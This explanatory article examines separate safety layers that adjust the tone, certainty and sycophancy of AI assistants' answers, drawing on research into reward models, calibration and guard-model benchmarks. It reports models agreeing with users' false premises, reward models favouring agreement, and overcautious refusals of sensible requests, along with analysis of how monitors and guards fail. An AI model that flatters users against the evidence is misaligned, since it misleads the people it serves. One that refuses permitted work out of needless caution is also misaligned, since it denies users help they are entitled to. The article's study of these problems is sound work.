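# Safety components that control the tone and certainty of AI assistants

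## What it means to put tone and certainty under a separate component

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to write more of it. When someone types a question, the model writes an answer. Besides giving information, the answer has a tone, expresses some degree of certainty, and either agrees or disagrees with what the person already thinks.

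In the simplest products, one model sets the tone and certainty of an answer as it writes. Some products and research systems give part of that job to a separate safety layer. The primary model still drafts the answer, but the safety layer can change, replace, label or withhold it. The layer may be another language model, a small program that sorts text into categories, or a mathematical adjustment to the primary model's internal workings. Developers also use such layers against plainly dangerous content, such as instructions for weapons. Tone and certainty are harder to control because there is often no forbidden sentence to detect.

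### One answer, taken apart

Suppose a user takes warfarin, a medicine that slows blood clotting. They ask an assistant whether they can also take ibuprofen for a sore back, and add that they are sure it is fine. Britain's National Health Service advises patients not to combine the two unless a doctor has agreed, because ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely (*Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements*). A bad draft might read: "You're right, that's completely fine! Lots of people take ibuprofen for back pain. Hope you feel better soon."

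The draft's claim that the combination is safe is false. The word "completely" raises the draft's expressed confidence, which is how sure an answer sounds to a reader, whether through words or a number. A hedge, a word or phrase such as "probably" or "I think", would lower it. The tone, which is the manner of the answer as distinct from its factual claims, is warm. "You're right" shows deference, the degree to which an assistant yields to the user's stated view or wish. Deference is often proper, since users are often right, but it becomes sycophancy when it goes beyond what the evidence or the user's interest warrants, as it does here.

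Each of these can change without the others changing. An assistant can refuse to agree and still be kind about it, or deliver a correct warning so timidly that nobody heeds it. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) similarly distinguishes being accurate from signalling one's limits, because a system can overstate its certainty about a correct answer, or invent something and properly flag it as unverified.

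A component meant to control only tone and certainty will soon have to change factual claims too. In the warfarin draft, lowering only the expressed confidence would give the user "that's probably fine", which is still wrong, and removing only the agreement would leave the same false claim in a neutral tone. A useful repair has to correct the claim: "Please don't take ibuprofen with warfarin unless your doctor has agreed to it, because together they make bleeding more likely. Paracetamol is a safer choice, at the lowest dose that controls the pain." This repair also changes the framing, meaning what an answer puts first, stresses or surrounds with warnings.

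A stock line about consulting a professional would not serve the same purpose either. Karnatak and colleagues argue that generic disclaimers and low confidence do not amount to humility; a good signal tells the user what to do about the limit, and it still holds when the user next asks whether one tablet would really hurt.

### Why developers do not simply trust the primary model

A developer could instead train the primary model to get its own tone and certainty right, but the training process makes this difficult. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers by predicting those choices, and the developer then trains the primary model to write answers that score well. The score therefore reflects what raters like about an answer's tone and certainty as well as its substance.

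*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined datasets in which raters compared answers, and found that they chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones but had no particular preference for emphatic ones. An open-source reward model trained on these data gave plain answers an average score of 4.03, emphatic answers 0.82 and hedged answers −1.86.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested that same reward model and four newer ones, and found that the penalty persisted. All five models scored a wrong answer higher without an expression of doubt in front of it, and their accuracy at picking the right answer fell by 22.6% on average when the right answer was the hedged one. Numerical confidence scores have a similar effect. When *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached random scores to answers, reward models tended to favour answers with high scores.

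Agreement can also earn approval, though less consistently, so training on approval can make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on the question. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show mathematically that training pushes a model towards agreeing with users' errors when, among the answers the model would already give, the agreeing ones tend to earn more reward than the corrections. They then wrote prompts that contained a user's mistake, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them all with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the top-scoring answer from an increasingly large pool increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

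Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a reward model answered correctly when no user had offered an opinion. When a user then suggested a wrong answer, the five models favored that answer in about 24% to 63% of cases. Both teams used public reward models, so these figures don't measure how strongly any commercial assistant favors users' opinions.

*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the warfarin case. It tested models on 50 requests with a false premise, such as an explanation of why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is the same drug. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50, although in earlier tests they had matched brand names to generic ones almost perfectly. When the researchers added permission to refuse and a reminder to recall the facts, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 47 of the 50 and gave the correct reason. The models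 are now old and the test is narrow. Still, it distinguishes failing to use a fact from lacking it, because the models had the relevant fact and a few added words changed whether they used it.

That is a reason to want some check on the primary model, but not necessarily a separate component, which may itself be a language model with much the same training.

### When each option acts

Two kinds of layer act before the primary model drafts anything. A router decides which model answers a message, and might send the warfarin question to a slower, more careful model, much as OpenAI has done with some sensitive ChatGPT conversations. The other kind adds a context note, which is text that the primary model reads but the user doesn't see. For the warfarin question, the note could contain a warning that the user has stated a belief about two medicines and an instruction to check the combination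 before agreeing.

Steering changes the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes to produce each word) while it drafts, to shift a trait of the output. For instance, an engineer who has found a pattern in those numbers associated with flattery can weaken that pattern as the model writes.

The remaining options act after the primary model has written a draft. A gate passes or blocks the draft without editing it. After a block, the product can have the primary model try again or show the user a refusal. An editor rewrites the draft before the user sees it. It could delete "You're right", correct the claim and move the bleeding risk to the front. A visible label adds a notice beside the draft without changing it, which might advise the user to check the combination with a pharmacist.

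The information available to the component depends on when it acts. A router acts before the primary model responds, so it has only the conversation so far to predict whether that model would handle it badly. An editor acts afterward and can work from the actual mistake, but the product must hold back the text until the editor has finished instead of showing it word by word.

### How much authority the layer has

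The options also differ in power. From weak to strong, a layer can advise, label, edit, replace or block.

| Authority | What the layer does | Who has the last word | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Adds a context note | The primary model, which may ignore the note | Only the finished answer |
| Label | Adds a notice to the answer | The primary model on the answer, the layer on the notice | Both the answer and the notice |
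| Edit | Rewrites the draft, or steers the wording as it forms | The layer | One answer, usually with no trace of the change |
| Replace | Routes the message to another model, or swaps the draft for a prepared text | The layer on the choice of source, the new source on the words | One answer, with or without notice of the switch |
| Block | Withholds the draft | The layer | A refusal or an error message |

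Steering is hard to place on the scale. It influences the wording as an editor would, but there is no unsteered draft to compare with the result, so even the developer cannot point to what changed in a given answer.

Stronger interventions are not always more visible. A block is the strongest intervention on the list and also an obvious one, so the user knows that something has intervened and can ask a pharmacist. An edit removes less, but the user has no sign that a second component changed the answer. A label is visible but has a weak effect. A user who sees a notice about bleeding next to "that's completely fine" gets two contradictory messages, and this user has already said which one they believe.

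### Calibration and faithful calibration

A layer that corrects how sure an answer sounds needs a standard for how sure the answer should sound. Researchers use two such standards, and they can conflict.

A model is well calibrated when the confidence it expresses matches how often it is right. If it sounds certain on all 100 questions but gets only 70 right, it is poorly calibrated, and a reader who takes its wording at face value will believe 30 wrong answers. Plain statements can convey that certainty too. In a trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on unhedged answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025), a conceptual paper without experiments, describes a model that assigns 70% confidence to each of fifty answers, gets 35 right and states all fifty flatly. The model's internal confidence is accurate, but the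 reader never sees it.

Faithful calibration means that expressed confidence matches the primary model's internal confidence, whether or not the answer is right. *MetaFaith* (2025) gives the example of a sentence that calls Obama an American politician, "possibly born in 1961". The sentence is faithful if the model's internal confidence is higher for the first claim than for the second, by about as much as the wording suggests.

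The model with 70 right answers may have been almost certain internally on 40 questions and evenly split on the other 60. Its expected score would then be 40 plus 30, which matches the result. If it wrote "I'm about 70% sure" every time, its calibration over the whole set would be excellent, but every answer would misreport its internal state, understating its confidence on the 40 and overstating it on the 60. The reverse failure matters more for the warfarin user. If the primary model is internally confident that the two medicines mix safely, "completely fine" is a faithful report, and a layer that checks only for faithfulness will let it through.

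Because developers can't read a model's internal confidence directly, they commonly estimate it by asking the model the same question several times and counting how many of the new answers don't contradict the first. This measures consistency, so a model that repeats the same mistake ten times is rated fully confident.

*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) applied this method to 13 models and 11 datasets. The test was lenient, since a model could use "perhaps" in its own way as long as the word matched a steady level of internal confidence. Within one dataset, the hedges held up fairly well. For GPT-5, the confidence level learned for hedges on some questions differed from the level measured on others by 0.11 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the other questions came from a different dataset, the difference grew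 to 0.26. Gemini 3.1 Pro was steadier, at 0.12, but its hedges all matched nearly the same level of confidence, so its choice of hedge carried little information. A layer that relies on the primary model's hedges to judge certainty is therefore using a poor measure.

### Misjudgement and friction

A layer can be wrong about how sure an answer should sound. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) presents an editor that adjusts the confidence of finished answers, and lists as a limitation that the result can be no better than the confidence signal the editor receives.

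The layer can also misread the user. The NHS's *Cautions with other medicines* lists ibuprofen and paracetamol as safe to take together, so someone who asks about them and says they are sure it is fine is correct. A layer that reacts to two drug names and a confident user would raise a false alarm, meaning it would intervene on a message or draft that needed no intervention. Intervening on the warfarin question could also be a false alarm, since the user's doctor may already have approved the combination. Fein and colleagues had the same difficulty with reward models. They could weaken the penalty on hedges by removing a single direction from the model's activations, but when they tried this on sycophancy, they could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing some other problem.

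Friction is the delay, needless warnings, unwanted changes of voice and blocked answers that the layer causes for users. Some friction occurs even when the layer's judgements are good, because better judgements can take longer. The most robust confidence signal in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* required repeated sampling from the model, which took significant computation.

The rest comes from caution that extends to reasonable requests. Chen and colleagues also retrained two models to reject illogical requests, which changes the primary model but exposes the same trade-off. GPT-4o-mini then rejected all 100 illogical requests about cancer drugs, up from 12. It complied with 15 of 20 logical requests, and the retrained Llama3-8B complied with 12. Chen and colleagues regard this as a successful balance, since the models explained their refusals. The sample of 20 is very small,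 but users whose sensible requests are refused may disagree.

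## Theoretical arguments for and against a separate component

### What an editor can learn from a draft

An editor with no medical knowledge and no way to look anything up could replace "completely fine" in the bad draft with something weaker. But nothing in the warfarin question or the draft indicates that the two medicines together make bleeding more likely, so the editor would have no grounds for treating this draft differently from an equally cheerful one about ibuprofen and paracetamol.

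The data-processing inequality, a general result from information theory (the mathematical study of signals), covers this case. Processing a signal cannot make it carry more information about something than it originally did. For example, enhancing a blurred photograph of a number plate can bring out a digit that is still faintly distinguishable, but if the blur has made a 3 and an 8 identical, any digit in the enhanced picture is a guess.

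Let R stand for whether the draft is right, D for the question and draft together, and E for the edited answer. If the editor produces E from D alone, then

I(R; E) ≤ I(R; D)

where I measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In other words, the edited answer cannot hold more evidence about whether the draft is right than the question and draft already held.

The editor can still correct systematic overstatement. Suppose the primary model gives 100 answers, all with complete certainty, and 70 are right. An editor with a record of the model's accuracy can relabel every answer as "70% likely". Calibration over the set is then perfect, but the 30 wrong answers have the same label as the others. The user has a reason to check all 100 answers but can't tell from the labels which to check first.

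The record of accuracy is itself outside information, and it can go out of date. If users start asking harder questions and only 50 answers in 100 are right, the 70% label overstates the model's reliability again. Liu and Cohan found a similar problem with GPT-5's hedges when they moved from one dataset to another.

Most real editors are language models with knowledge of their own, so the inequality doesn't apply to them in this strict form. An editor that has learned about warfarin can recognise the mistake. Even a second copy of the primary model might recognise it, because a draft doesn't always use everything the model has learned, as Chen and colleagues showed with their drug questions.

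The inequality also doesn't account for the effort it takes to use information. If a draft recommends 400 mg three times a day but gives the total as 1,600 mg, a reader can find the error by multiplying. An editor that points it out adds no information in the technical sense, but it helps a reader who wouldn't have checked.

Beyond that, the layer needs another source of evidence. Retrieval (looking up relevant documents) can supply facts that the draft lacks. Repeated sampling shows whether the draft is typical of the model's answers. Access to the model's internal states might reveal uncertainty that is not apparent from the wording.

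To see what repeated sampling could add, suppose the model answers each of the 100 questions five more times. All five new answers match the draft in 60 of the 70 cases where the draft was right, and in 12 of the 30 where it was wrong. The layer can now separate the 72 drafts that matched every new answer, of which 83% are right, from the 28 that didn't, of which 36% are right.

The Brier score, a common measure for stated probabilities, shows the gain. It is the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better.

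| Evidence behind the labels | Labels on the 100 answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None, drafts left as written | 100 at 100% | 0.30 |
| The model's past accuracy | 100 at 70% | 0.21 |
| Past accuracy and repeated sampling | 72 at 83%, 28 at 36% | 0.16 |
| Perfect knowledge of each answer | 70 at 100%, 30 at 0% | 0 |

The invented figures for repeated sampling illustrate the method's weakness with repeated mistakes. The label on the 12 wrong answers that the model repeats rises from 70% to 83%, and the warfarin draft could be one of those answers. Retrieval would be a better defence against such mistakes, provided the layer finds the right document and applies it to the right patient.

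Internal states are a less settled source of evidence. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) lists several possible warning signs, including answers that diverge across samples, outputs that change under small disturbances, and unusual patterns in a model's hidden activations. The paper cautions that these signs vary by model and task, and treats them as hypotheses rather than validated diagnostics.

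A useful layer must also turn a good signal into the right action. Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026) formally separate these two steps in their position paper *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*. Monitoring and evaluation produce a signal, and a control policy maps it to an action such as revising the answer, looking something up or declining to answer. They warn that poor critique or unstable verification can steer a system away from a good answer. A layer could also detect real uncertainty about a drug dose and respond by making the tone gentler, which would leave the user no safer.

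### When an intervention is worth its cost

Decision theory offers a simple rule for when to act. Let p be the probability that a message or draft needs an intervention. If the layer intervenes, the mistake it risks is a false alarm, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of one false alarm. If the layer does nothing, it risks missing a real need, at an expected cost of p × C_miss. Intervening is the cheaper choice when

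(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the layer should act whenever p exceeds 1/10. The threshold falls to 1/100 if a miss is 99 times as bad. A warfarin user can read a needless warning about bleeding in a few seconds, but omitting a needed one could put them in hospital, so a layer should give that warning even when the user has probably asked a doctor already.

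The rule assumes that an intervention always works when someone needs it, but C_miss should include only the harm that the intervention would have prevented. If half the users who need a warning ignore it, the 9-to-1 ratio drops to 4.5-to-1 and the threshold rises from 10% to about 18%. A developer who counts the full harm of every miss will therefore intervene too often.

When the problem is rare, even a good detector has trouble reaching the threshold. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thinking or intent. Suppose a detector flags 90% of those messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Both rates are assumptions for the sake of the example. In a million messages, the results would be:

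| | Signs of suicidal thinking | No such signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 9,995 | 10,445 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,505 | 989,555 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,445 alarms, 450 (4.3%) are correct. The detector makes few mistakes per message, but harmless messages outnumber dangerous ones by about 2,000 to one. Catching every dangerous message would raise the share of correct alarms only to 4.8%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 31%. A developer in this position therefore gains far more from recognising harmless messages than from catching the last few dangerous ones.

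OpenAI describes the same trade-off and compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It also cautions that these conversations are hard to detect and measure, and that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve. It estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, fewer than 1% of the same assumed detector's alarms would be correct.

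Whether 4.3% is good enough depends on what the alarm triggers. There are about 22 false alarms for every true one, so intervening is worthwhile when a miss is more than 22 times as harmful as a false alarm. Suppose the product adds one line with a crisis helpline number below an otherwise normal answer. If a needless line does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 1,000, intervening is worthwhile when more than about 0.1% of alarms are true, and 4.3% is well above that threshold.

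If the product instead ends the conversation and shows a prepared text, the harm to a user who didn't need it might be 100 units, since they lose the answer and may feel accused of something. The threshold rises to about 9%, and the same detector no longer justifies the intervention. A harsh response may also hurt the person who is at risk, if it cuts them off while they are asking for help. There is no agreed way to weigh these outcomes, but under any reasonable weights, the layer should require stronger evidence of risk for interventions that do more harm when they are mistaken.

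The 4.3% is also an average over different kinds of messages. Someone who describes a plan and a date is far more likely to be in danger than someone who quotes a bleak song lyric, and both may be among the 10,445 alarms. Suppose the detector gives 500 of its alarms a high score, and 300 of those are right. The probability of danger in that group is 60%, which is high enough to justify the harsh response under the assumptions above. Among the other 9,945 alarms it is 1.5%, which justifies only the helpline number. A layer with graded responses can use this difference, but a layer with a single on-off rule has to respond to every alarm in the same way.

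False alarms also accumulate. If each harmless message has an independent 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, a user who sends 100 such messages has a 63% chance of at least one. In practice, false alarms are unlikely to be independent. A nurse who writes about suicide prevention every day would probably see many while most other users see none, so a few people can find a product unusable even when its overall false alarm rate is low.

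The formula also assumes that someone could check afterwards whether an intervention was needed. OpenAI had clinicians rate model responses to mental health conversations, and they agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. Some of a layer's apparent errors will be cases where experts would have disagreed with each other.

Overstated certainty differs because wrong answers are much more common than suicidal messages. In the earlier example, 30 answers in 100 were wrong. A mediocre detector that flagged 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones would raise 18 true alarms and 14 false ones, so more than half its alarms would be correct. That could be reasonable if each alarm only triggers a second fact-check. But if each alarm adds a hedge, 14 correct answers become less useful, and people may learn to ignore the hedges.

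### Why a separate component might judge better

A second component can have different incentives from the primary model. Developers could train a checker only on whether it finds real errors, so that it gets no reward for sounding sure or pleasing the user. This advantage disappears if they train the checker on the same approval ratings as the primary model.

Separation also gives auditors a single component to examine. A developer can store the input and output of an editor or gate. An auditor could then check how often the component intervened, on which subjects, and whether the final answer was better than the draft. In an ordinary model, the tendency to flatter is spread across billions of parameters, alongside everything else the model has learned.

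A separate component is also faster to change than a trained model. Training takes time and doesn't always produce the intended behaviour, whereas a developer could add a warning about a newly discovered drug interaction to a separate layer the same day. OpenAI's models, for example, can lag behind its Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants them to behave. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list updates to the Model Spec in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, and another edition followed on 29 October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's acknowledgement that its current models do not yet fully reflect that edition.

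For a quick change in tone, though, it is often easier to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. In January 2026 OpenAI did this to make the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, without retraining the model or adding a second component. Speed is a stronger argument for a separate component in the case of rules that the primary model tends to ignore even when they are in its instructions.

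The main technical objection to a separate checker is that it may have the same weaknesses as the primary model. Suppose the primary model gets 10 answers in 100 wrong, and the checker misses one error in ten. If the two models' mistakes are independent, one of those 10 wrong answers reaches a user. But models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes, and the checker could then miss six of the 10, even though it still catches 90% of errors on a general test. A developer therefore needs to test the checker on the mistakes that the primary model makes.

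Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, and they try to avoid it by making the checker unlike what it checks. For example, a boiler may have an electronic controller and a relief valve that opens at a set pressure. The valve is far simpler than the controller. It responds directly to the pressure, so a faulty reading in the controller cannot affect it, and opening it makes the boiler safer.

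A layer for tone and certainty rarely has these advantages. It may be another language model, as complicated as the first. Without retrieval, it depends heavily on the primary model's account of the facts. It also has no safe default like releasing steam, because a blocked or heavily hedged answer can leave the warfarin user without the warning they needed. The comparison works best for narrow tasks. A small program that looks up named pairs of medicines in a database of interactions is a lot like a relief valve, but it can't correct a draft that flatters someone's business plan.

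### Proposed designs that nobody has properly tested

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an epistemic control loop that would monitor for instability, contradiction and drift while the model generates an answer, and then adjust how it picks the next words. They argue that current models express guesses, inferences and recalled facts in the same fluent prose, and have no component to interpret the internal differences between them. A second layer would show users cues about uncertainty and conflicting evidence, because a user who already agrees with a fluent answer may take it as confirmation.

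The proposal identifies a real problem but probably understates what models can already do. Some models write out hidden reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to detect and correct mistakes. The loop's technical design was also still under development for a later instalment in the April 2026 version of the paper, so there is no working system whose errors could be counted.

*Box Maze* (Zou, 2025) reports test results for a design with three parts. A memory loop records each reasoning step with a time stamp, and a logic loop checks that conclusions follow from their premises. A "heart anchor" stops the answer when two demands conflict, such as when a user insists that their life depends on the assistant confessing to a conversation that never took place. In 20 hostile scenarios, the reported rate of violations fell from 40% without the design to below 1% with it.

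Those numbers are very weak evidence. Zou prompted language models to act out the three parts instead of building them, so the experiment tested elaborate instructions and not a separate component. Twenty cases are also too few to establish a failure rate below 1%. Even if none of them failed, the true rate could be as high as about 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. In another test, which removed one part at a time, the paper reports failure rates of 45%, 28% and 35% with ten cases per condition. None of those rates is possible, because ten yes-or-no results can only produce multiples of 10%.

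One of Zou's scenarios is more informative than the totals. A user who may have only months to live asks for help with a love letter and wants to add the sentence "I will always be watching you." The simulated design stops because it takes the sentence to describe an intrusion into someone's physical space, and Zou counts this as a success. Most people would read the sentence as tender, so for a layer that controls tone, this looks like a false alarm, and a cruel one for someone who may be dying. In the next round, the user imagines being reincarnated as the recipient's cat and watching over the children, and the design allows it. Zou attributes this to the design having no way to track gradual shifts in meaning across a conversation.

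### Whose confidence the answer reports

Suppose the primary model writes "I'm certain", and an editor that uses a record of past errors changes it to "I'm about 70% sure". The new sentence may better reflect how likely the answer is to be correct, but it no longer accurately reports the primary model's confidence. The 70% is the whole product's estimate, although the answer still uses "I".

Many users won't mind if a separate component adjusts an assistant's stated confidence. Weather services correct the raw output of their forecasting programs for known errors, and someone deciding whether to take an umbrella doesn't care what the uncorrected program predicted. On this view, an assistant's stated confidence should be the best available estimate of how likely the answer is to be right.

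The assistant's case is harder because users can ask follow-up questions. If a user asks, "Why only 70%?", the edited sentence may appear in the primary model's context as its own. Unless the product also passes on the editor's reason, the model has no access to it and may invent a plausible one. An editor could avoid this by writing what it has evidence for, such as "Answers of this kind have been right about 70% of the time."

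OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) asks the assistant to be forthright about its knowledge and confidence. It rules out lies of omission, where the assistant withholds something that would materially change the user's understanding. It also rules out white lies. If a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will forgive him, the assistant may be kind, but it may not say it is sure she will. When a user gives their own view along with a factual question, that view should not change the factual part of the answer.

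These rules are part of what OpenAI calls the chain of command, which ranks instructions by authority. Root rules are at the top, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System rules set by OpenAI come next, followed by instructions from the developer of an app, instructions from the user, and guidelines. Context alone can override a guideline, so a request to talk like a pirate is enough to set aside the guideline against swearing. The rules on lying and sycophancy have user-level authority, so overriding them requires an explicit instruction.

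A context note outranks the user if OpenAI adds it as a system message or if an app's developer adds it. A note that merely asks for a calm and reassuring tone does not permit the model to call warfarin and ibuprofen a safe combination. However, the model can sometimes follow an explicit instruction to deceive. In one of the document's examples, a developer tells a bot called Fred to deflect questions about which model it runs on, and the compliant answer is "I'm not sure". OpenAI adds that misleading people in this way may still violate its usage policies. It also promises that customisation in its own consumer products will not override anything above the guideline level, which protects the rules on honesty.

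The chain of command is a set of instructions for models, so it is clearer about what instructions a context note can contain than about how an editor may change a finished draft. If an editor changes "I don't know" to "probably", the user gets a misleading answer even though the primary model followed the honesty rule.

### Care and paternalism

The October 2026 edition keeps this order of authority. It groups the rules under five values, which Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm reduction, honesty and transparency, respect for human agency, and care. OpenAI removed most of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that style should follow each user's preferences, language and culture. It kept stricter guidance on objectivity. A user or developer may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model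 shouldn't infer such a request from what the person seems to want to hear.

Users can therefore largely choose the tone, while a change in substance needs an explicit request. A layer that stopped drafts from distorting facts to please someone would fit this division well, but one that gave every distressed user the same clinical voice would fit it badly. In an example from the new edition, a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat later asks about a Supreme Court decision. The good answer gives both supporters' and critics' views, and the bad one slants the coverage without telling the user.

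The new edition also addresses paternalism. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the AI blogger thezvi, quotes a passage in which OpenAI rejects a model that follows instructions only literally or aims for immediate approval. OpenAI equally rejects a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants, "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse." The model should instead raise considerations the user may have overlooked and leave the decision to them.

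OpenAI gives the example of an angry email that the user may later regret sending. An assistant can point this out before the user sends it, but an editor that silently made the email politer would make the decision for them, even if they were later glad of the change. The same reasoning favours visible labels and advice over silent edits wherever the layer has to guess the user's interests. It is weaker when the layer corrects a false claim, since a user who asks whether two medicines are safe together has already said what they want to know.

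Users sometimes ask an assistant in advance to restrain them. thezvi discusses a user who tells the assistant not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake. Under OpenAI's rule, the model checks with the user first, and follows a later instruction that explicitly overrides the earlier one. thezvi would let users make their earlier instructions harder to override. A similar case for tone might be a writer who asks for blunt criticism and then, after a bad review, asks whether the book is good after all. A layer that held the assistant to the first request would enforce the writer's own rule, so it would be easier to defend than one that applied a developer's idea of what is good for writers.

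OpenAI presents its ranking of instructions partly as a guard against models that act on their own idea of what is good. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. This limits paternalism by the model but not by the company, which still writes the highest-ranking rules. Models also may not follow a written rule. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how closely models follow the Model Spec, and a separate component would need its own tests.

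Gebbie and Gebbie (2026) make a harsher criticism in *The Ethics of LLM Sandbox and Persona Dynamics*. They describe a "reality gap" between the world that a model's guardrails and trained persona allow it to describe and the world in which the user has to act. They argue that creating such a gap deliberately is unethical because it knowingly moves the risk of being misinformed onto the person least able to notice it. They call this "reality laundering" and think the danger is greatest when people seek orientation on a decision and cannot easily check the answer.

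Gebbie and Gebbie draw a parallel with banking, where formal risk controls did not prevent huge trading losses at Société Générale or at JPMorgan in the "London Whale" affair. They argue that a safety system can satisfy its own rules while the real risk moves somewhere else. The equivalent for an assistant would be to answer the warfarin question by recommending professional advice and saying that everyone is different, without mentioning bleeding. The user still wouldn't know about the danger, even though no sentence in the answer was unsafe.

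The paper proposes a distinction between refusing harm and refusing reality. The distinction works well for that answer, which refuses reality and prevents no harm. It is less clear when the true information is dangerous, as with a lethal dose, because withholding it refuses both. This reasoning applies to the primary model's trained manner as much as to any added component, so it is an argument against a certain kind of caution, whatever its source. Much depends on the word "knowingly". A developer who lowers the stated confidence of answers that are wrong 30% of the time makes that confidence more accurate, while one who lowers it on every medical answer to reduce legal risk makes it less accurate, though users could see identical wording in both cases.

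### Who is responsible for the final answer

Suppose the warfarin user ends up in hospital after reading an answer that two components produced. The primary model's draft may have contained a clear warning that an editor then softened because the user seemed anxious. A different company may have built the editor, while the company that runs the product chose the threshold at which the editor acts. The user saw only the final answer, and each company can blame another for it.

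Responsibility is hard to establish even without a layer. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that it is often impossible to tell from the logs whether harmful medical or legal advice resulted from deliberate misuse, ordinary confusion, an interface that encouraged too much trust, or a model that drifted when someone rephrased a question. A layer adds another possible cause, but it could also provide the missing evidence if the developer keeps the draft, the signal that triggered the intervention, the version of the rule in force and the final text.

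The record of drafts would help an investigator more than it would help the user at the time. Ji and colleagues point out that the same intervention may support good judgement, go unnoticed, encourage overreliance or create friction, depending on the interface, the workflow and the arrangements for accountability. A pharmacist who can open the original draft beside the edited one can disagree with the edit, but a patient on a phone usually can't. Keeping every draft also means storing what people wrote about their health, including the thousands of harmless messages the layer flagged by mistake.

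## Benchmark tests of gates and correctors

A gate decides whether a draft should reach the user. Most gates rely on a guard model, a language model trained to sort text into safe and unsafe. The guard model scores the draft together with the user's message. If the score exceeds a threshold, the product can block the draft, have the primary model write another one, or send the draft to a corrector.

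Researchers have mostly tested guards on harmful content such as violence and hate speech. A high detection rate on that material doesn't mean a guard could recognise flattery or false certainty. The tests are still useful because a gate for tone would work in much the same way and probably have similar problems with false alarms, unreliable scores and delay.

### Checking a complete draft

A typical guard reads the whole conversation and predicts a single word, "safe" or "unsafe". Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Reconstructed* that this training encourages a guard to react to a few suspicious phrases and ignore the rest. When the researchers revealed requests to several guards a little at a time, the estimated probability of danger often jumped to nearly 100% as soon as a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared.

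Their alternative, LLaDA-Guard, uses a model that fills in missing words. It hides about 15% of the words in the draft and measures how well the model can predict them when the text carries the label "unsafe", then does the same with the label "safe". It averages the results over three random choices of hidden words and computes

score = log P(draft | question, unsafe) − log P(draft | question, safe)

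A positive score means the draft is more probable under the "unsafe" label. If it is four times as probable, the score converts to an 80% probability that the draft is unsafe.

That conversion assumes that half of all drafts are unsafe. If only one draft in 1,000 is unsafe, the same fourfold evidence gives a probability of about 0.4%. A developer therefore needs to adjust the guard's score for how common the problem is among the product's users before comparing it with an intervention threshold.

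Lek and colleagues compared LLaDA-Guard with 12 other guards. The table shows six of the 13. F1 is a score out of 100 that is high only when a guard catches most of the unsafe text and is usually right when it raises an alarm. The false alarms come from a separate set of harmless requests, such as "how to kill a mosquito", that contain alarming words. The calibration gap is the average difference, in percentage points, between a guard's confidence in its verdicts and how often those verdicts were right.

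| Guard | F1 | False alarms on harmless requests | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 84.9 | 12% | 9 |
| WildGuard 7B | 84.8 | 23% | 11 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.8 | 20% | 14 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.1 | 5% | 10 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 70.1 | 72% | 26 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 35.7 | 2% | 16 |

LLaDA-Guard and WildGuard are almost equal on F1, but WildGuard raises nearly twice as many false alarms. ShieldGemma 27B raises the fewest, though its low F1 suggests it does so by missing most of the unsafe text. The false-alarm test uses deliberately difficult requests, so its percentages don't indicate how often a guard would interrupt ordinary conversations.

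The guards' confidence scores are only roughly calibrated. LLaDA-Guard has the smallest average gap between confidence and accuracy, but its gap ranges from 2 points on one set of answers to 14 on another, where Qwen3Guard does slightly better. A threshold that suits one kind of conversation may therefore not suit another.

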